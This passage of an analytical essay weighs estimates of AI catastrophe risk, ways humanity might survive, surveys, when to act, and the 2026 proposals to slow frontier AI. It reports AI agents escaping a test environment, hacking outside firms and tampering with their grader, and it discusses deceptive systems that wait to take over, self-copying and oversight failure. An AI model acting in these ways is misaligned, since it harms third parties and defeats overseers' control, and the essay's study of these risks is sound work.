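Carlsmith's total covers only AI that seeks power in ways nobody intended. It excludes cases where AI gives too much power to the wrong people, and catastrophes from misaligned AI that doesn't seek power. It therefore leaves out much of the displacement argument. Lifland put the probability of any catastrophe caused by AI at 35% to 40%, compared with 30% for the six premises together.

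Extra routes to catastrophe add little when each is very unlikely. Ten independent routes with a 0.1% chance each give a combined chance of about 1%. People can also count one route twice under different names, for example by adding the probability of "AI takes over by hacking" to that of "AI takes over", which already includes it.

### Asking how humanity would survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from the other end. They begin with an argument that has just two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. They then describe four main ways in which one of these could turn out false:

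- **Technical plateau.** The science is too hard, so nobody manages to build AI that is powerful enough.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research.
- **Alignment.** Very powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying us.
- **Oversight.** Some powerful AI has dangerous goals, but people can reliably detect and disable it.

They find a difficulty with each. AI has improved quickly, and companies are spending heavily to improve it further. A ban would need the whole world to agree, but every country would gain by continuing the research. AI may come into conflict with people over resources or over their attempts to control it. Oversight would have to work almost perfectly for a very long time. If the chance of a disastrous failure were only 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one in a thousand years would be 63%.

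Humanity survives if any one of the four stories comes true, so the chance of destruction is the chance that all four fail. Cappelen and his colleagues calculate it for several imaginary people, who estimate each story's chance on the assumption that the ones before it have failed:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
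| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

The pessimist gives each story nine times the chance of failure that the strong optimist does. Multiplying the chances for all four stories makes the pessimist's estimate of the chance of destruction more than 6,500 times as high.

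These figures can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's 5%. They cover a few thousand years, so they include dangers that arise long after 2070. They count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices about their lives, but not a future in which AI governs people while leaving them a good deal of personal freedom.

Listing ways to survive also doesn't give Soares and Lifland what they wanted. They think many things may all have to go right, but on this list one is enough, so disaster still requires all of them to fail. The list does change the burden of explanation. Cappelen and his colleagues think people who dismiss the risk should have to say which survival story they believe and why. For example, someone who gives a 50% chance that at least one of the two plateaus will happen can keep the risk below 5% only by being more than 90% sure that alignment or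 oversight will work.

This is a reasonable demand to make of someone who says the risk is negligible. But a sceptic may not be able to name what will save us, just as people in 1950 couldn't have said exactly how the world would avoid nuclear war for the rest of the century. The four stories may also be incomplete. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI can become very capable without becoming very powerful, because people can limit what they let it do. This differs from a scientific barrier, a ban on research, or catching a dangerous system that already has the power to destroy us. If we count it as a fifth story and give it a 50% chance of preventing catastrophe, the moderate optimist's risk falls from 6% to 3%.

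The stories can also interfere with one another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety system that stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because no disaster happens, governments see no need for a ban, and a later AI gets past the same safety system and destroys humanity. Improving one layer of safety might therefore weaken another, though this doesn't mean that anyone should allow the city to be destroyed.

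### What surveys have found

The newest large survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for which the institute questioned AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in May and June 2026. It asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. Experts answered for two scenarios, one in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and another in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. The median answers were:

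| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Unlike Carlsmith's, this question would count a plague that killed a billion people even if humanity recovered, and it would exclude a peaceful but permanent loss of control. The survey's estimates therefore cover the displacement argument only where displacement ends in mass death.

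The survey also asked about an AI-driven event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster thought this 70% likely by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert. The superforecasters' high estimate fits their answers to Carlsmith's premises, where most of their optimism was about the later stages. Some respondents to the 2026 survey were similarly optimistic because they expected smaller disasters to make governments act before a very large one happened.

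The disagreement between groups is long-standing and hard to resolve. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of the world's people by 2100 at 2.13%, and the median domain expert put it at 12%, as Rose Hadshar and the institute reported. The institute then brought together 22 people from opposite sides to work on their differences, this time about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the sceptics' figure as 0.12% and the concerned group's as 20%.

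Past accuracy doesn't show which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on 38 of the tournament's questions that had been resolved by mid-2025. Skill at these near-term questions also may not carry over to forecasts about the year 2100.

Answers depend heavily on who is asked. The AI researchers' median was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50% for nearly the same question among the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk. People who go to such an event are probably more worried than most. AI Impacts took more care to avoid this problem by inviting about 20,000 researchers without mentioning risk,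 though only 15% took part. The median was also 5% among respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI. This suggests that many of the answers were quick guesses, but it also makes it unlikely that the result came from people who were already very worried about AI.

The form of the question can matter even more. In one experiment, people gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower when the researchers first mentioned some very unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning, and then asked for odds of "1 in X". AI Impacts points out that only one study has found such an extreme effect. Even so, those people probably did not have a settled probability in mind.

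Language models agree with one another about the risk much more than people do. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models the same question that AI researchers had been asked. The models' median answer was 10%, and 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, while 90% of the researchers answered between 0% and 70%. The models' agreement is poor evidence that 10% is right, because they learned from much the same text, including published surveys.

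### What the numbers can be used for

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure is 10% to 20%, has said that anyone who gives such a probability "is really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). This is close to the truth for the totals, because there is no record of other civilisations building advanced AI from which to calculate a survival rate. Careful people given the same premises have reached 0.2% and 30%, so a change from 5% to 7% in anyone's estimate means almost nothing.

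Even a rough guess can rule out extreme probabilities. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a million must be almost certain that at least one step will fail, and neither the theory nor the evidence supports that much confidence that any particular step will. Someone who puts it at 99% must be almost certain of every step in some route, including that people would fail to contain the damage after repeated warnings. Figures from below 1% to several tens of per cent are harder to exclude. Whether a risk at the lower end of that range would justify drastic measures is a separate question.

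The estimates for individual steps are more useful than the totals because they show what people should argue about and what evidence might change their minds. Carlsmith and the superforecasters could spend years discussing how soon powerful AI will arrive without coming much closer to agreement. They would learn more from seeing how governments and companies responded to a serious accident. Carlsmith would have reason to lower his 40% for disempowerment if they quickly contained the damage and fixed its cause, while the superforecasters would have reason to raise their 5% if governments and companies went on as before because no one wanted to fall behind.

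## Whether the danger calls for action now

Someone can accept a 5% chance of catastrophe and still think it is too early to do anything expensive about it. The Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, but nobody spends money today to prepare for that. Whether to act now on AI depends on how soon dangerous systems might arrive, how long it takes to prepare for them, what the preparation costs, and what people would learn by waiting.

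### An example: starting now or in three years

Suppose that safeguards take four years to build, and that dangerous systems have a 5% chance of arriving each year. If people start now, the chance that the systems arrive before the safeguards are ready is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%

If people wait three years for better evidence, they will be unprotected for seven years and the chance rises to 30.2%. If the yearly chance is only 0.5%, the total is 2.0% without the wait and 3.4% with it. Waiting adds about 12 percentage points of risk in the first case and about 1.5 in the second.

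Whether that is worth avoiding depends on what would be lost by starting sooner. Suppose a catastrophe is a loss of 100 and starting three years sooner is a loss of 5, perhaps because new medicines arrive later. People should then start now if the yearly chance is 5%, and wait if it is 0.5%. Someone unsure which rate is right should start now if they give the higher one more than about a 35% chance. If the loss from starting sooner is only 1, they should start now at either rate, and if it is 15, they should wait at either rate.

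People might also use the wait to learn how to build safeguards faster. But if three years of study cut the building time from four years to two, the chance of being caught unready would still be 22.6% at the higher rate. Study would have to cut the building time to one year for waiting to carry the same risk as starting now.

Another worry is that safeguards designed today might not work on the systems that actually arrive. If people discovered this only after four years and had to start again, they would be unprotected for eight years, with a 33.7% chance that the systems would arrive in that time. Even so, waiting would be the better choice only if early work failed more than three times in four, and this assumes that people who waited would get the design right.

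The four-year figure is invented, but laws and treaties often take that long. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a sentient tree who takes a day to say hello to another tree.

### When the forecast dates keep moving

Sceptics often point out that people who predict imminent superhuman AI keep pushing back their dates. The AI 2027 team published its scenario in April 2025. By November, when the joint essay appeared in Asterisk, three of the scenario's authors had moved their median dates for strong AGI later: Daniel Kokotajlo from 2028 to 2030, Eli Lifland from 2031 to 2035, and Thomas Larsen from 2031 to 2033. They attributed the change to events since April and to improvements in their forecasting model.

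A predicted date that is pushed back two to four years every seven months will never arrive, but the delays don't seem to have continued. Patel reported in 2026 that Kokotajlo gave a better than even chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029. That is hard to reconcile with a median of 2030 for strong AGI, so Kokotajlo has probably moved the date earlier again.

Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. Linch cites experts in 1997 who thought it would take a century for computers to beat people at the board game Go. It took less than 20 years. In 2022 surveys, the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to write simple Python functions until 2027.

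These mistakes are a good reason not to adopt a policy that makes sense only if strong AGI arrives in a particular year, but a weaker reason to relax. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, a median six years away implies a 37% chance of arrival within four years, and a median ten years away still implies a 24% chance. Moving the median back four years therefore lowers the chance of being caught unready by only about a third.

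Linch thinks uncertainty about when dangerous systems will arrive makes the matter more urgent, if anything. This is true when the uncertainty makes early dates more likely. If people knew that the systems would arrive in exactly ten years, and safeguards took four, they could safely wait six years before starting. If the systems were equally likely to arrive in five years or in fifteen, the average would still be ten, but people would have to start within a year to be sure of being ready. Linch's point fails when the uncertainty only adds later dates. Someone who used to be sure of five years, and now thinks it could be five or thirty, has less reason to hurry. The point also doesn't apply to doubts about whether the systems would be dangerous, which lower the risk.

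### Present harms and ordinary mistakes

Other critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does through biased decisions, misinformation and the loss of privacy. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out this argument in steps. In its version, talk of extinction attracts investment in AI, gives technology executives more influence over policy, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. Each effect then takes attention away from present harms.

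Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for most of this. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom. In 2024 California's governor signed laws about deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models. They also cite an analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that Google searches about AI ethics and funding for organisations that work on it had held steady or grown while talk of extinction increased. Co-author Risto Uuk worked for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a well-known call for a pause in 2023, so the paper isn't entirely disinterested. They concede some trade-offs. For instance, cleaning biased text out of training data may do nothing to prevent a takeover.

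A better version of the objection is about lawmakers' limited time. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that the US government is rushing to regulate the most advanced AI with shortcuts and old laws written for other industries, but has never dealt with the data brokers, app stores and cloud companies that AI depends on. They are not arguing for waiting, though, because they want Congress to do more, including setting up an expert agency.

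Swoboda and colleagues also discuss what they call the argument from human frailty. On this view, AI is dangerous only because people are careless, greedy or too trusting, so society can prevent a catastrophe by dealing with those familiar faults and needn't spend much on studying superintelligence. They reply that people may have to study the extreme cases to find out which faults matter most. If a defender of the argument counts every failure to foresee a danger as human frailty, the argument becomes trivially true and no longer helps anyone decide what to do.

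Some ordinary precautions help with both kinds of danger. A company that limits what an AI agent can access protects itself against a clumsy agent as well as a hostile one. These measures are the easiest to justify early because they are useful even if no catastrophe happens.

### Later chances to stop

A sceptic may also think that people will have plenty of chances to intervene later. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful, malevolent computer was "don't build one". If somebody did, people could still refuse to automate the whole economy or to give the system access to weapons, and they could switch it off. Blake Richards and colleagues added that a superintelligent system would try to preserve people because it would need them to supply its energy and chips, much as people need plants for oxygen.

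Swoboda and colleagues think these chances would be of little use once a superintelligent system existed, because it could make money on financial markets, hack into weapons and keep copies of itself on other computers. They think there is a better chance when people decide whether to build it, but people would have to recognise the danger in time and agree to stop. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked companies to pause for six months, and none of the leading ones did.

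This reply works partly by definition, since a superintelligence is assumed to be better than people at almost everything, including getting around obstacles. Weaker systems will come first, and people can probably switch those off, so there will likely be chances to intervene. But people can use those chances only if they have prepared. A company that wanted to stop at the critical moment would need a way to check that its rivals had stopped too, and developing one could take years. The argument is therefore a good reason not to stop AI development today, but it does little to justify delaying work on the means to stop it.

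### Whether accidents would give warning

People who prefer to wait often expect a smaller disaster to come first and persuade everyone. Some people who fear extinction hope for something similar. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne worry that preventing small disasters removes the pressure for a ban, and they suggest that it might be better to let accidents happen and make use of them.

Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, object that this would expose people to serious harm for a ban that might never come or might prove unnecessary. They also doubt that it would work. After an accident that killed a few people, companies could say they had fixed a technical glitch. After one that nearly killed everyone, it might be too late to control the technology. And a system that behaved well until it was sure of winning would give no warning.

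Sterri and Skjelbred would rather rely on anger about lost jobs, which is harder to dismiss as a glitch. Unions in many countries could demand an international ban on advanced AI research. In the short run, this might mean supporting *faster* automation, because workers who lose their jobs gradually may blame themselves and never unite. They admit that this is ethically dubious and that mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power. The plan also doesn't fit what has happened so far, because AI seems mostly to have reduced the hiring of beginners, the kind of gradual loss they think wouldn't mobilise anyone.

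The events of 2026 are a small test of how people respond to accidents. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its agents had escaped a closed testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective", in which some sacrificed themselves for the group's success and some tried to hack the program grading them.

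The incident made a strong impression inside the industry, and Amodei gave it as one of two reasons for wanting to slow down. The government responded more mildly. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which the companies should make sure their models don't hack other systems. But Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

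An accident with victims would probably provoke a stronger reaction, but the people in charge may ignore the warnings that come before it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### Whether anyone can test the claims

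The investor Marc Andreessen complained in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that people who predict catastrophe offer no testable hypothesis. This is partly fair, because if someone believes that a dangerous system will behave well until it can take over, no amount of good behaviour will change their mind. Nor can anyone test the prediction by experiment and try again if it goes badly.

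Many steps in the argument are easier to test than its conclusion. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly in their forecasts and beliefs about causes, and rarely about present facts. The computer scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both considered extinction unacceptable and agreed about the current state of the technology, but disagreed about how fast capabilities would arrive and whether people could recover from failures.

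We would learn a good deal about how fast capabilities arrive from three more years of observation. In September 2026, for example, Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a swarm like OpenAI's might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If AI agents are nowhere near this by the autumn of 2027, he was too alarmed.

Waiting would tell us much less about whether people could recover if a far more capable system got out of control. People can practise on weaker systems, but that may not settle the question. The claim that people would recover is just as hard to test as the claim that they wouldn't. This difficulty doesn't favour either side, but it does make waiting less valuable, because some of the most important evidence will arrive too late to use.

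### The proposals to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They worried that AI would soon automate AI research and that progress would then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. They said that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

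The request was more modest than some coverage suggested. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the tools were for slowing development if that ever became necessary. OpenAI supported the statement in similar terms, saying that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Mowshowitz argues that without groundwork in advance, it will be too late to coordinate.

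In September Amodei went further and called for companies to slow down now. His plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* has three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that the evaluators can check whether the companies keep their safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
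3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were so weak that studying them to understand dangerous ones would have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. The same reasoning applies in the example above, where early work is a bad investment if it is very likely to be useless. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

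In November, Amodei rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside companies, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government might be able to block training or releases. Parekh (2026) reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to itself.

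A fixed wait would slow AI research least if progress stayed slow, as many sceptics expect, and most if an intelligence explosion began. Suppose each model takes 120 days to build with the help of the last one. Adding 60 to 90 days would reduce the pace to between 57% and 67% of what it was. If AI research sped up until each model took only 30 days, the same wait would reduce that faster pace to between 25% and 33%. These figures somewhat exaggerate the effect, because researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait. Nobody knows whether 90 days would be long enough to find a well-hidden fault.

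Some people think Amodei asks for too little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with much of the plan but considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. He also objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race by racing to build superintelligence itself.

### Who would gain from early rules

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies get rules written for their own benefit. In September he had told the companies that they could slow down without asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks wanted product liability, not government approval, to keep AI companies careful. Sacks also told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

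The charge has some merit. If an audit costs $20 million, it takes 0.04% of the revenue of a company with revenue of $50 billion, but 40% for a company with revenue of $50 million. And if everyone has to slow down equally, whoever is ahead stays ahead. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that when Amodei wrote this, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

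Other parts of the plan fit the charge less well. Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than the federal government, and he doesn't want companies to escape liability by showing they followed the rules. A company looking for protection would normally want the opposite. The speed limit would also restrict the companies with the best models the most. Whether the law helped incumbents would depend mostly on its details, such as whether it exempted small developers.

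Karpf and Sacks both distrust Anthropic's proposals but draw very different conclusions. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, and thinks a race among unregulated companies is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. Sacks would leave safety largely to the developers, which is a strange remedy if the worry is that large companies put their own interests first.

Liability would give companies some reason to be careful, and strict new European rules take effect on 9 December 2026. But a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $10 billion. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep liability and add regulation, which seems right for the most extreme risks.

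Early rules may still be bad. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues for light regulation that deals with the main concerns without holding back innovation. Londono expects members of the new Congress to want heavier regulation, but the president could veto any bill. A real drawback of acting early is that a poor rule can outlast the reasons for it. Legislators could reduce this risk by making the rules expire after a few years unless Congress renewed them.

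### Measures that both sides support

The two sides agree on more than the arguments about a slowdown suggest. Under the White House accord, each company should have:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of independent board members that oversees all of this.

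Amodei signed the accord and called it "a start". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei has also praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents.

The AI 2027 team and Narayanan and Kapoor had already agreed on similar measures in the joint essay. They want the law to require leading developers to disclose their safety measures, and they want independent auditors to examine systems both during and after training. They also support stronger protection for whistleblowers, legal protection for outside safety researchers, and more technical expertise in government. Both sides think a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one.

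These measures are much less burdensome than a slowdown, and most of them would be useful even if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They also make waiting less dangerous, because governments that know what is happening inside AI companies can react sooner. The remaining dispute is mainly over whether governments should be able to compel companies to act. If an auditor working under the accord finds a model unsafe and the company releases it anyway, the accord gives the government no new power to stop the release.
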